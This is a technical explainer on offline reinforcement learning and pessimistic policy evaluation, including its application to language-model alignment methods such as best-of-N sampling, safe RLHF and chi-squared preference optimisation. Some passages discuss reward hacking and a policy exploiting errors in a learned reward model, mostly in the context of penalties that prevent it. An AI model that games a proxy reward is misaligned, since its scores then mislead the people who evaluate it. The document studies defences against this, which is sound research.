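Suppose each trajectory has 20 decisions, the logging policy takes the first action half the time, and the candidate always takes it. A logged trajectory then has weight 2²⁰, about a million, if all 20 of its actions are the first one, and weight zero otherwise. In a log of 10,000 trajectories, there is about a 1% chance that any trajectory has a nonzero weight, so the estimated return is zero in the other 99% of logs. Yet such a log contains about 100,000 trials of the first action. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, these trials give the action's average reward with a standard error of at most 0.002, and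 that average is enough to predict the candidate's return.

The problem is easy because earlier actions have no lasting effect. More generally, a state describes the situation fully enough that, once the state and action are known, the earlier history doesn't help predict the reward or the next state. Trajectory weighting doesn't use this property. If two students reach the same state by different routes, it can't use what happened to one afterwards to predict what would happen to the other.

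### Value functions and the Bellman equation

A value function does use it. Q^π(s, a) is the expected total reward, discounted by γ per step, from taking action a in state s and following π from then on. It satisfies the Bellman equation:

Q^π(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × average of Q^π(s′, π)

R(s, a) is the average reward, s′ is the next state, and Q^π(s′, π) is the value of s′ averaged over the actions π might take there. The return J(π) is Q^π(s₀, π), the value of the starting state. If the first action in the example has an average reward of 0.6 and γ is 0.95, the value Q of always taking it satisfies Q = 0.6 + 0.95Q, so Q = 12. The largest possible return is 20.

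A learner who guesses some function f instead of Q^π can check it one step at a time. The Bellman error of f at a state and action is f(s, a) minus what the right-hand side of the equation gives when f replaces Q^π. These small errors determine the error in the return exactly:

f(s₀, π) − J(π) = (average Bellman error over the states and actions π meets) / (1 − γ)

The average discounts later steps. The result holds because, in the sum of discounted Bellman errors along a trajectory of π, each step subtracts the value of the next state and the next step adds it back. On average, this leaves the guessed value of the first state minus the total discounted reward. In the example, a guess of 13 has a Bellman error of 13 − 0.6 − 0.95 × 13 = 0.05. Dividing this by 1 − 0.95 = 0.05 gives 1, the amount by which 13 exceeds the true value of 12.

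### Covering states instead of trajectories

The learner can measure Bellman errors only where the log has data, while the formula needs them where π goes. Let C_π be the largest ratio, over all states and actions, between π's discounted share of time spent there and the log's share. The average squared error under π is at most C_π times the average squared error in the log, so

| f(s₀, π) − J(π) | ≤ √C_π × (root-mean-square Bellman error in the log) / (1 − γ)

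In the two-action example, C_π is 2 however long the trajectories are, while the trajectory weight is 2 raised to the power of the horizon. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* points out that evaluating a policy requires the data to cover only the states and actions that arise under that policy, not those that would arise under the optimal policy.

State coverage can still fail even with a divergence limit on each action. Suppose a tutoring course has an advanced unit that students reach only if the service chooses "next topic" over "review" 50 times in a row. The behaviour policy π₀ chooses "next topic" with probability 0.80, and the candidate chooses it with probability 0.96. No action weight exceeds 1.2, and the KL divergence of each decision is only 0.11. But 13% of students reach the advanced unit under the candidate, compared with one in 70,000 under π₀. A log of 10,000 students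 probably contains nobody who got there, so it wouldn't show whether the unit goes badly for students. No method can recover what happens in the advanced unit from such a log without assumptions that connect the unit to the rest of the course.

Such assumptions can greatly reduce the coverage the log needs. If value functions and their Bellman errors are linear in a few features of the student, such as past scores, the log only has to vary in the feature directions in which the candidate's students vary. Jiang and Xie show that this kind of coverage can be adequate even when the ratio C_π is infinite.

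The argument also depends on the log recording the state. If a student's tiredness matters and the log omits it, the learner can treat the student's entire history as the state. But then coverage is defined by the ratio of the probabilities of whole histories, which is the trajectory weight again.

### Bounds from value functions that fit the log

Xie, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, turn these ideas into a lower and an upper bound. The learner starts with a class F of possible value functions, for example all those that a certain formula can represent. For each candidate policy π, it keeps the functions whose estimated Bellman error on the log is below a threshold, and computes

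L(π) = smallest f(s₀, π) among the functions kept

U(π) = largest f(s₀, π) among the functions kept

If Q^π is among the functions consistent with the data, J(π) lies between the lowest and highest returns computed from those functions. A candidate policy that enters states missing from the log usually gets a wide interval, because the functions can take different values in those states and still fit the data.

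The Bellman error is hard to estimate from logged steps because random transitions add squared error even when the value function is correct. Suppose state A leads with equal probability to B, which pays 1, or to C, which pays 0. The true values of A, B and C are 0.5, 1 and 0. The next state's value is always 0.5 above or below A's, so the true function has a squared error of 0.25 per trajectory. A wrong function with values 0.5, 0.75 and 0.25 has a squared error of 0.0625 at A and another 0.0625 at B or C. Its total of 0.125 is lower than the true function's, no matter how large the log is.

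The learner can correct for this by subtracting the unavoidable error due to chance. For each f, it finds the function in F that best predicts f's targets (the reward plus the value f gives to the next state) and subtracts that function's squared error from f's. The true function then scores 0 and the wrong one 0.0625. But this works for every f only if F also contains the best predictor of f's targets, an assumption called Bellman completeness.

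The validity and tightness of the bounds therefore rest on different assumptions. The bounds are valid if F contains Q^π, a condition called realizability, and the threshold is large enough. They are tight if F is also complete for π and the log covers π. Enlarging F can break completeness, because each added function brings new targets that F must also be able to predict. Replacing a neural network that seems too small with a bigger one may therefore not fix the problem. Completeness also can't be dropped in general. Jiang and Xie cite a proof that realizability and a bounded C_π alone are not enough to estimate a return accurately from a reasonable amount of data.

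Now suppose the learner chooses the candidate π̂ with the highest L(π). With probability at least 1 − δ, for any comparison policy π in the candidate set,

J(π) − J(π̂) ≤ constant × V / (1 − γ) × √( C_π ln(|F| |Π| / δ) / n )

where V is the largest possible return, n is the number of logged steps, and |F| and |Π| are the numbers of value functions and candidates. Every candidate's value function must be in F, but completeness and coverage are needed only for the comparison policy. As with single decisions, π̂ is nearly as good as any candidate that meets these two conditions, or better.

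Choosing the policy with the highest estimate instead would replace C_π in the guarantee with the largest ratio among all the candidates. That ratio can be too large for the guarantee to be useful, whatever the log. For example, if each sequence of actions leads to a different state, two actions per step over 100 steps give 2¹⁰⁰ end states, too many for any log to cover.

With pessimism, the learner gets this result without knowing C_π. A simpler rule would subtract an error margin proportional to √C_π from each estimate, but the learner can't compute that margin because C_π depends on how the environment works. The spread of the functions that fit the log serves as the margin instead, and it can be computed, at least in principle.

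But the constants are large. The threshold for the squared Bellman error is 139V² ln(|F| |Π| / δ) / n when F contains every candidate's value function exactly. With a million value functions, a million candidates, γ = 0.95, C_π = 2 and δ = 0.05, the proof requires hundreds of millions of logged steps to guarantee that L(π) is at most 0.1V below the true return. It also assumes that the logged steps are independent, although steps from the same trajectory are not. The theorem therefore shows that the amount of data required need not grow exponentially with the horizon, but it guarantees almost nothing for a log of ordinary size.

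### PSPI: improving a policy against its worst value function

Finding the policy with the highest lower bound means comparing every policy in the candidate set, which is usually impossible. PSPI, short for pessimistic soft policy iteration, is the practical alternative of Xie and colleagues. It starts with a policy that picks actions uniformly at random and repeats two steps for K rounds:

1. Find a pessimistic value function f for the current policy, by minimising f(s₀, π) plus a multiple of the estimated Bellman error.
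2. In every state, multiply the probability of each action by exp(η f(s, a)), where η is a small positive number, and rescale the probabilities to add up to 1.

The final policy picks one of the K policies at random at the start of each trajectory and follows it to the end. If three actions start with equal probabilities and have values of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.4, one update with η = 1 changes their probabilities to about 0.32, 0.39 and 0.29.

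The proof splits each round's shortfall against a comparison policy into three parts. The first is the Bellman error of f in the states the current policy visits, which can't increase the shortfall because f underestimates the current policy's return. The second is the Bellman error in the states the comparison policy visits, which is small if the log covers that policy. The third is how much higher f's values are for the comparison policy's actions than for the current policy's. The gradual updates make its average over K rounds shrink in proportion to √(ln A / K), where A is the number of actions, so four times as many rounds halve it.

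The log never has to cover the policies that PSPI produces, but F must be complete for every policy the algorithm might visit, not just the comparison policy. When F is linear in known features, the first step is a standard optimisation problem that a computer can solve efficiently.

### PEVI: lowering every value by its uncertainty

Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, apply pessimism in every state instead of only at the start. Their algorithm, pessimistic value iteration or PEVI, works backwards from the last decision. At each step it does the following:

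1. Fit a regression that predicts the reward plus the lowered value of the next state.
2. Subtract a penalty b(s, a) that is at least as large as the regression's error, except with a small probability.
3. Choose the action with the highest lowered value, and use that value when fitting the step before.

With a finite table of states, the penalty can depend on how often each state-action pair appears in the log. *Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism* (2021) uses a penalty of H/√(count), up to constants and logarithms, where H is the number of decisions in a sequence. For linear models, the penalty is larger when the pair's feature vector points in a direction that is rare in the log.

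Working backwards from the last decision, one can show that the lowered values are below the chosen policy's true values in every state. The chosen policy's expected return is then below the best policy's by at most twice the total penalty the best policy would incur on average. Suppose there are ten decisions with rewards between 0 and 1, and the log contains 10,000 visits to each state-action pair that the best policy reaches. Ignoring constants, each penalty is 10/√10,000 = 0.1, so the shortfall is at most 2 out of a possible 10. With a million visits to each pair, the bound would fall to 0.2.

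Jin and colleagues distinguish two sources of error. The first, spurious correlation, occurs in Buckman and colleagues' 1,000-action example, where a rarely tried action looks best by chance. The penalty eliminates this error. The second, intrinsic uncertainty, comes from having too little data on the best policy. For linear problems, they prove that no algorithm can remove intrinsic uncertainty and that PEVI is the best possible up to factors that depend on the horizon and the number of features.

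PEVI doesn't limit how far the learned policy can diverge from π₀, and its proof holds even if π₀'s probabilities are unknown. The rule that collected the data may have changed over time in response to earlier results, as long as the rewards and next states came from the same environment.

The number of trajectories needed also grows much more slowly with the horizon than it does with trajectory weights. For the table version, *Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism* bounds the shortfall by a quantity proportional to √(H⁴SC / n), where H is the horizon, S is the number of states, C measures coverage of the best policy and n is the number of trajectories. If C stays the same, doubling the horizon multiplies the trajectories needed for a given shortfall by 16, whereas with trajectory weights it squares d2.

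This approach needs a stronger assumption about the model, because subtracting the penalty can produce a function outside F. The regression must therefore be able to predict the targets for any function, not only those in F. Jiang and Xie show that, for models linear in known features, this assumption holds only if the environment's transition probabilities are also linear in those features. Xie and colleagues argue that lowering the value in every state is more pessimistic than necessary. Their bound is pessimistic only about the starting state, and in linear problems with few actions it reduces the data needed by a factor of the number of features.

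### Why neural-network versions lose the proof

Neither proof applies to the neural networks that most practical systems use. With neural networks, the first step of PSPI trains two networks against each other, one to find a pessimistic value function and one to estimate the unavoidable error. This is hard to do reliably, so existing implementations update values backwards, from later decisions to earlier ones. But when the number of decisions is fixed, this sets the later values before the learner reaches the first decision, where PSPI is supposed to apply its pessimism.

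PSPI's updates also treat each state separately, whereas a policy network shares its parameters among all states, so improving its choices in one state may worsen them in another. If training trades off these effects across the states in the log, the trade-off may be wrong for the states the comparison policy visits, even if the log covers them.

In PEVI, a neural network can easily replace the regression, but nobody has a reliable way to compute the penalty for it. A common substitute treats the network's last layer as a fixed set of features and uses the linear formula. That formula assumes the features were given in advance, but the network learned them from the same log. These versions may still perform well, but the penalty they subtract is no longer a proven bound on the error.

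### Combining value functions with state weights

Jiang and Huang (2020), in *Minimax Value Interval for Off-Policy Evaluation and Policy Optimization*, avoid completeness by using a second class of functions. Its members w(s, a) are guesses at the ratio between the candidate's visits to a state and action and the log's. In the two-action example, the right ratio is 2 for the first action and 0 for the second (up to the factor 1/(1 − γ) that turns shares of time into discounted totals). For any value function q and weight function w, they compute

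M(w, q) = q(s₀, π) + average over the log of w(s, a) × [ r + γ q(s′, π) − q(s, a) ]

M equals J(π) if either q is the true value function or w is the true ratio. With the true q, the bracket averages to zero for every state and action, whatever w is. With the true w, the second term exactly corrects any error in q. Because the formula doesn't square the bracket, chance variation in the next state averages out and doesn't have to be subtracted.

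If the class of value functions contains the true one, then for any fixed w, J(π) lies between the smallest and largest values of M(w, q) over q in the class. The learner can search over w for the highest lower bound and the lowest upper bound. If the weight class contains the true ratio instead, the two classes swap roles. The two intervals are nearly the same with their ends reversed. So with its ends in the correct order, the interval is valid if either class is right, and its width measures how wrong the other class is. If neither class is right, the interval may not contain J(π).

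The main derivation assumes that the learner knows the averages exactly, as if the log were infinite. With a finite log, the intervals are valid only after the learner adds margins for sampling error, although *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* credits them with finite-sample validity. Jiang and Huang call such margins typically loose in practice and use the bootstrap in their experiments. *Bi-Level Offline Policy Optimization with Limited Exploration* builds the sampling margin into the interval and then chooses the policy with the highest lower end. Its bound requires the true value function to be in the value-function class but does not require completeness. A poor weight class widens the interval without making it invalid.

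### CoinDICE

*CoinDICE* (Dai, Nachum and colleagues, 2020) concentrates on sampling error instead. Its method also estimates state weights and doesn't require π₀. It reweights the log in many ways, so that some recorded steps count for more and others for less, and keeps the versions whose divergence from the original is at most ξ/n. Each version implies a return for the candidate, and the lowest and highest of these returns are the ends of the interval. The learner finds them with two optimisations, whereas a bootstrap would take thousands of repetitions.

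With ξ = 3.84, the probability that the interval contains the true return approaches 95% as the log grows. This guarantee assumes independent logged steps, a unique solution to the optimisation, and features that can represent the true value function. It no longer applies if the learner also trains the features.

Dai and colleagues also prove a finite-sample version, which they describe as conservative and leave out of their experiments. With 10,000 logged steps and two function classes of modest complexity (a VC dimension of 10 each), ξ would have to exceed 6,000, making the interval roughly 40 times as wide.

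For each setting, Dai and colleagues drew 200 logs and measured how often the intervals contained the true return. They compared CoinDICE with three methods applied to trajectory weights: Bernstein's inequality, Student's t and the bootstrap. With a single decision between two actions, CoinDICE's intervals contained the true return about as often as intended and were especially narrow. Student's t and the bootstrap also came close to the intended rate, though less so with little data.

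CoinDICE's advantage over the other methods was larger in long problems, where its intervals were consistently narrower and had more accurate success rates. In FrozenLake, a grid with slippery squares, the logged trajectories had 100 steps and came from a policy with a return of 0.24, while the candidate's return was 0.74. In Taxi, which has 2,000 states, the trajectories had 500 steps.

CoinDICE did less well on Reacher, a simulated robot arm with continuous movements, using 25 trajectories of 100 steps and a small neural network. Dai and colleagues suggest that the optimisation didn't find the exact solution. The test was also easier than it sounds, because the "true" return was the median estimate of many neural networks trained on logged data. An error that all the networks shared would not have counted as a failure. The good results on the two smaller problems are therefore better evidence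 about the method than the Reacher results.

*Model-based Bootstrap for Offline Policy Evaluation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes high-confidence evaluation as relatively underdeveloped. For problems with a finite set of states, it proposes a bootstrap that generates new trajectories.

### Modelling only the optimal value function

The methods above need a class that contains the value function of every candidate. Many popular algorithms, including Conservative Q-Learning, model only Q*, the optimal policy's value function. In *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q*-Approximation and Partial Coverage*, Liu, Snyder and Wei (2026) prove that this can make the decision harder, though it looks like an easier task. A learner may need an arbitrarily large log even if the class contains Q*, is complete and has only four members, and the log covers the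 optimal policy well.

The counterexample begins with a choice between two actions, u and v. One has an average reward of 0.5 and the other 0.5 + Δ, and the learner doesn't know which is which. The better action leads to a random state in a large group B, and the worse one to a random state in a large group A. From group B, the process moves to a final state where a familiar action, z, gives a reward of 1. From group A, it moves to a final state where z gives a reward of 0. In that state, one of two other actions gives a reward of 1 and the other gives −2, but the log contains neither action.

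Under optimal play, every state in both groups is worth 1, so Q* can't be used to tell which group a state belongs to. But a cautious learner will only use z, which makes the groups worth 1 and 0 for that learner. If it has to guess between u and v, it loses about 0.5 on average. To do better, it must either detect the difference Δ in the first reward, which takes about 1/Δ² samples, or see the same intermediate state in two separate records, which takes about √S samples if there are S states. With Δ = 0.001 and a trillion states, either method takes about a million samples. Logging complete trajectories doesn't remove the difficulty when the horizon is long.

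The theorem of Xie and colleagues is consistent with this. It requires the class to contain the value function of the policy that always uses z, and that function differs between the groups. Since the groups are unknown in advance, the class would need a function for every possible way of dividing the states, and the amount of data the theorem requires would grow with the size of the class.

Liu and colleagues also show that some forms of pessimism work badly in this setting. Suppose two value functions fit the log. The first assigns a value of 1 to action x and 0 to action y. The second assigns 0.49 to x and 0.51 to y. A learner that maximises its worst-case return picks x and loses at most 0.02. Some earlier methods for Q* instead pick the value function whose best action is worth least, then take that function's best action. Here they pick the second function and choose y, which loses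 1 if the first function is true.

Their own algorithm chooses a mixture of policies by its worst-case shortfall across all environments that fit the remaining value functions, giving less weight to environments whose best policy the log covers poorly. Its guarantee needs a further condition. A clear gap between the best and second-best action in every state is enough, and so is including a penalty for distance from a reference policy in the goal itself. With such a penalty, the data needed to get within ε of the best penalised return grows like 1/ε², compared with 1/ε⁴ in an earlier analysis. The same work gives the first such analysis of Conservative Q-Learning beyond problems with a finite table of states.

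## How are these guarantees applied to language models?

A language model that answers prompts is a policy for a one-step problem, where the prompt is the situation and the whole response is the action. The behaviour policy π₀ is usually the reference model, which is the model before the new round of training. A candidate can be a retrained model or a rule for picking among several responses from the reference model.

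A language model generates a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the importance weight of a response is the product of its tokens' weights. If a candidate makes each of 500 tokens 1% more likely, the response has a weight of about 145.

The reward usually comes from a reward model, a second network that learns from people's choices between pairs of responses. Most reward models assume that the probability of people preferring response a to response b is

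Pr(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(b) − r(a)))

where r is the score. This is the Bradley–Terry model, from 1952. A response that scores one point more than another wins 73% of the time. Researchers call training a language model to get higher scores reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It normally includes a KL penalty for distance from the reference model.

### Best-of-N sampling as a divergence limit

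Best-of-N sampling draws N responses from the reference model and returns the one with the highest score. A response must be drawn to be returned, and the probability of drawing it at least once in N draws is at most N times its probability in a single draw. So no response, however long, becomes more than N times as likely as it was under the reference model.

If no two responses have the same score, the other divergences follow from the response's rank. Let u be the probability that a fresh response from the reference model scores lower. For a random response from the reference model, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A draw with rank u wins if the other N − 1 draws all score lower, which has probability u^(N−1). Any of the N draws could be the winner, so the weight is

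w = N u^(N−1)

Averaging w² over u gives the second moment, and averaging w ln w gives the KL divergence:

d2 = ∫ N² u^(2N−2) du = N² / (2N − 1)

KL = ∫ N u^(N−1) ln( N u^(N−1) ) du = ln N − (N − 1)/N

Both integrals run from 0 to 1. For N = 16, d2 is 8.3 and the KL divergence is 1.84.

| N | Largest weight | d2 | KL | Effective sample size of 10,000 logged responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 0 | 10,000 |
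| 4 | 4 | 2.3 | 0.64 | 4,375 |
| 16 | 16 | 8.3 | 1.84 | 1,211 |
| 64 | 64 | 32.3 | 3.17 | 310 |
| 256 | 256 | 128.3 | 4.55 | 78 |

*Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that the KL formula is an upper bound when the reference model gives some responses a substantial probability, as real models do. For example, if the reference model gives the top-scoring answer half the time, best-of-N can at most double that answer's probability, however large N is.

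Unlike a KL limit alone, best-of-N puts a known cap on every importance weight, and it gives the learner a short list of candidate policies fixed in advance.

### Choosing N from logged outcomes

Raising N always raises the average reward-model score, but the responses may get worse. Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment*, show this on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. With one reward model, the selected answer's score kept rising with N, while accuracy could peak and then fall. They choose N from a log that contains one response and one true outcome per prompt, and assume that the user accesses the model through an interface that hides the probabilities of its responses.

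The user doesn't need those probabilities, because the weight depends only on the response's rank. For each logged prompt, the method draws M extra responses and counts how many score below the logged one. The estimated weight, ŵ, is unbiased for any M of at least N − 1 and never exceeds N. The same extra responses can be reused for every N.

The method also uses a model that predicts the true reward. Its estimate of the return is the average over prompts of

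predicted reward of the best-of-N response + ŵ × (observed reward − predicted reward of the logged response)

The second term corrects for errors in the predictions, so the estimate is unbiased even if the predictions are poor. Good predictions reduce the estimate's variance. The score and the prediction model must both come from data outside the log.

To choose N, the method estimates each candidate's improvement over the reference model and subtracts c standard errors to get a lower bound. It sets c using a bootstrap. Each repetition multiplies every prompt's deviation from the average by a random number and records the largest standardised error over all N. After 2,000 repetitions, c is the 95th percentile of the recorded values. The lower bounds then hold simultaneously, and unlike a union bound, this method accounts for the correlation between candidates. The method picks the N with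 the highest lower bound, or N = 1 if no bound is above zero.

The estimate is unbiased for any number of prompts, but the error rates are guaranteed only asymptotically. As the log grows, the probability of choosing an N worse than the reference model falls to at most the chosen level, here 5%, and the chosen N becomes nearly as good as the best on the list. A learner can also get a finite-sample guarantee by applying the empirical Bernstein inequality to (ŵ − 1) times the observed reward. With the 3,973 prompts in the GSM8K experiment and eight values of N above 1, the margin for N = 8 would be about 0.12, which is more than any method gained in four of the experiment's six settings.

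The six settings combined three small models (Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3.5-4B) with two reward models, OASST and Skywork. At N = 256 the effective sample size was about 25. The formula for d2 gives 31, and the difference comes mostly from noise in the estimated ranks. Intervals meant to contain the true return 95% of the time contained it in only 75% to 90% of runs. Intervals based on weights alone contained it in 92% to 95% of runs, but were 1.7 to 5.5 times as wide.

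The hardest setting was Qwen3.5-4B with the OASST reward model, where N = 1 was the best choice. The table shows the results of 100 runs.

| Rule for choosing N | Average change in accuracy (percentage points) | Runs with lower accuracy than N = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Always 256 | −1.50 | 100% |
| Highest estimate | −0.82 | 73% |
| Highest lower bound | −0.19 | 14% |
| Highest lower bound, weights alone | 0.00 | 1% |

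The lower-bound rule did harm in 14% of runs instead of the intended 5%, and adding N = 512 to the list raised the rate to 33%. Schweisthal and colleagues measured harm on separate test questions, so this isn't an exact check of the theorem, but it fits the poor coverage at large N. One likely cause is that the correction term can be negative. If most answers are right and the predictions are high, a wrong answer with a weight in the hundreds lowers the estimate sharply. Many logs contain too few such answers, which makes the estimate too high and the margin too small. A lower bound based on weighted rewards alone tends to be too cautious.

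With the Skywork reward model, which ranked answers well, none of the rules did harm, and being cautious only made the gains smaller. For Gemma-2-2B, accuracy rose by 20.6 points with the lower-bound rule and by 22.9 points with the rule that picks the highest estimate.

### A safety test for a retrained model

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, adapt the data-splitting test of High Confidence Policy Improvement to language models. From separate human comparisons, they train a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harmfulness. Their method, High-Confidence Safe RLHF, then splits the prompts into two sets and works in three steps:

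1. On the first set, it trains the language model to raise the reward while keeping the average cost, plus a multiple of the standard deviation, below a threshold τ. The multiple is larger than the final test requires, because training compares many versions of the model on the same prompts.
2. The trained model answers the second set of prompts, the cost model scores the answers, and Student's t gives an upper bound on the average cost.
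3. If the bound is at most τ, the method returns the model. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found".

The test needs no importance weights because the new model can answer the held-out prompts without anyone acting on its answers. The cost model's scores replace the logged outcomes.

Under the theorem, the probability that the method returns a model with an average cost above τ is at most δ. The theorem assumes that the average cost on the test prompts is normally distributed. If the costs are bounded, Hoeffding's inequality can replace this assumption. Future prompts must also resemble the test prompts. Chittepu and colleagues warn that users may rephrase harmful requests to avoid detection, which would weaken the guarantee.

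Three models were trained in the experiments: Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and LLaMA3.2-3B. The method was run 30 times on the smallest to measure its failure rate, with 1,000 training examples per run, τ = 0 and δ = 0.1. It never returned an unsafe model. Thirty runs without a failure are only just enough to show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 10%. All 30 candidates passed the test, so the experiment doesn't show whether the test would catch an unsafe one.

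Another experiment used LLaMA3.2-3B with 4,000 test examples and lowered the threshold τ from 0 to −12. High-Confidence Safe RLHF met all five thresholds, while Safe RLHF, an earlier method without a test, missed the two strictest. The experiment included only one run at each threshold.

Both experiments measured safety with the cost model itself. As a separate check, Chittepu and colleagues asked GPT-4 to compare the new method's answers with Safe RLHF's on 100 new prompts. GPT-4 rated the new method's answers more harmless in 46 cases and less harmless in 29.

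The threshold of zero also has no fixed meaning. Bradley–Terry training uses only differences between scores, so adding 5 to every cost would fit the human comparisons equally well. Safe RLHF adds training terms that raise the costs of harmful answers and lower those of harmless ones. Chittepu and colleagues leave these terms out, so a cost below zero doesn't necessarily mean people would call the answer harmless. The constraint also applies only to the average cost. If 1% of answers have a cost of 50 and the rest have a cost of −1, the average is −0.49 and the model meets the threshold.

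### Limiting the average risk

Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, let the data determine how far a new policy may move from a safe one. They start with a safe policy π₀, whose expected loss is at most α, and a new policy π that someone has trained in any way. The loss could be 1 for a false answer and 0 otherwise. Their method clips the new policy:

π_β(a | x) is proportional to the smaller of π(a | x) and β π₀(a | x)

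The clipped policy is almost exactly the safe policy π₀ when β is small, and moves to the new policy π as β grows. It needs no retraining. The system draws a response from π, accepts it with probability min(1, β π₀/π), and draws again if it rejects the response.

To choose β, the method starts with a very small value and increases it for as long as

Σ w̃ᵢ ℓᵢ + w̃_max B ≤ α

Here ℓᵢ are the logged losses and B is the largest possible loss. The w̃ᵢ are the importance weights of the clipped policy, and w̃_max is the largest weight the next response could have, all scaled to add up to 1. The second term accounts for the worst case, in which the next response has loss B. Suppose the log contains 1,000 responses with an average weight of 1 and no violations, B is 1, and α is 0.05. The largest unscaled weight can then be at most about 53, so the size of the log limits how far the policy can move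 even when the log contains no violations.

The theorem bounds the expected loss of the next response by

α + max(α, B − α) × ε

where ε is the average relative change in β when a different observation is left out of the data. If B is 1, α is 0.05 and ε is 0.05, the bound is 0.0975, nearly twice the intended risk. The proof uses exact weights, which are too expensive to compute, so the practical algorithm estimates them. It also says nothing about the reward, so the clipped policy may be far from the best candidate.

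This guarantee limits the average risk over draws of the data, whereas most of the guarantees described so far limit the probability of returning a bad policy. Suppose a method returns a policy with no risk on 90% of logs and a policy that fails half the time on the other 10%. Its average risk is 0.05, so it meets an average guarantee with α = 0.05. Suppose another method returns a policy with a risk of 0.05 on 95% of logs and a policy that always fails on the rest. It keeps the risk at or below 0.05 with probability 0.95, but its average risk is 0.0975, which is above α.

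An average guarantee implies a weak high-probability one. By Markov's inequality, if the average risk is at most 0.05, the returned policy has a risk of 0.5 or more on at most 10% of logs. Prinster and colleagues consider an average guarantee suitable for deciding whether to deploy a policy across a population, but less informative about a particular action in a particular context.

Their experiment with medical questions uses a related method, not policy control itself, to remove doubtful claims from GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers so that the average share of false claims among those kept stays below a target. The method met every target and usually kept more true claims than an alternative with a high-probability guarantee.

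The policy-control experiment closest to language modelling used a transformer with only 14 million parameters to improve artificial sequences of 32 tokens. Without control, more than 80% of the model's proposals soon broke the problem's rules. Policy control kept this share near the chosen limit. With limits above 60%, it also found slightly better sequences than uncontrolled training, probably because it wasted fewer attempts on invalid ones.

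### Chi-squared instead of KL in preference training

Direct Preference Optimization, or DPO, trains a language model on human comparisons without a separate reward model. Under a KL penalty of strength 1/η, the best policy's weights w are proportional to exp(ηr) for each prompt. Solving for the reward gives

r = (1/η) ln w + a constant for the prompt

The constant cancels when people compare two responses to the same prompt. DPO can therefore use (1/η) ln w as the score in the Bradley–Terry formula and adjust the policy until it predicts the comparisons well.

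Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that the KL penalty is too weak to stop the policy from exploiting errors in the learned reward. Their method, chi-squared preference optimisation, replaces ln w with w + ln w, which corresponds to a penalty of half the chi-squared divergence plus the KL divergence. If rewards are between 0 and 1, the best policy under this penalty has no weight above 1 + η. For η = 10, this cap is 11, compared with about 22,000 under the KL penalty.

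They illustrate the difference with a prompt that has four possible responses. Half the time, the reference model gives a familiar response worth 0.5. It gives each of two rare responses with probability 1/(2n), where n is the number of comparisons. One rare response is worth 1 and the other 0, and the learner doesn't know which is which. The fourth response is worth 0.

With n = 1,000, about 14% of logs contain neither rare response, so the learner has to guess. If it guesses wrong and η is 13.8, DPO gives the worthless rare response a probability of about 0.5, and the return falls to about 0.25. The chi-squared method gives that response a probability of about 0.004 and chooses the familiar response 99% of the time, for a return of about 0.49. A stronger KL penalty would reduce DPO's error but also keep the policy too close to the reference model. Huang and colleagues prove, with a more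 elaborate example, that no penalty strength solves the problem for DPO.

Their main theorem says that, with probability at least 1 − δ and a suitable η, the shortfall from any comparison policy is at most

constant × V e^(2R) √( d2 ln(|Π|/δ) / n )

Here R is the range of the rewards, V caps the differences between the policies' implied scores, and d2 is measured for the comparison policy. The other candidates may be badly covered. The best η depends on d2, which the learner doesn't know, and with a standard setting of η, the bound contains d2 instead of √d2. The proof assumes that the comparisons follow the Bradley–Terry model, that both responses in each pair come from the reference model, and that the candidate set contains the best policy for the penalised goal.

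The theorem shows what makes learning hard, but a developer couldn't use it to report a guaranteed gap, because the constant is unspecified and d2 is unknown. The factor e^(2R) is about 7 for R = 1 and about 22,000 for R = 5. It gets so large because comparisons contain little information about how much better one response is when that response almost always wins.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) also recommends replacing the KL penalty in RLHF with a chi-squared penalty, based on both theory and experiments. It defines reward hacking as what happens when optimising a proxy reward breaks its correlation with the true reward, and finds that the chi-squared penalty prevents this better than existing methods.

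In practice, the logged responses often come from other models, which breaks the assumption that they come from the reference model. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) tested the chi-squared method on UltraFeedback, a dataset of responses from many models, including GPT-4. The paper compared it with DPO plus imitation of the logged responses, and with a new method, PEPO. PEPO trains several models on separate parts of the data, gives each response the lowest probability that any of them assigns, and then rescales the probabilities. The table shows how often another language model preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's.

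| Original model | DPO plus imitation | Chi-squared | PEPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 69.7% | 70.7% | 76.1% |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 72.4% | 82.8% | 87.2% |

These figures come from a single random seed. They are somewhat too high because Barla and colleagues report each method's score from the training epoch that did best on the benchmark itself. PEPO's guarantee covers only finite tables of prompts and responses, and the tested version simplifies the method.

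The chi-squared penalty measures uncertainty only if the reference model π₀ is the policy that produced the data. In a small example where a different policy produced the data, the best of three responses made up 93% of the logged responses, but π₀ gave it a probability of 0.00025. The chi-squared method therefore treated that response's high estimated reward as unreliable and chose a worse response.

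### What a bound on a learned score establishes

Suppose a developer shows that a new model's average score is at least 0.8, except with probability 0.05. This is a fact about the reward model's verdict on answers to prompts like those in the test. It doesn't show that people would give those answers an average rating of 0.8, or that they would prefer them to the old model's. Let r̂ be the learned score and r the rating people would give. Then

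average rating = average score − average of (r̂ − r)

with all three averages taken over the new model's responses. The confidence bound covers only sampling error in the average score. Scoring a million more prompts would shrink that error and leave the last term unchanged.

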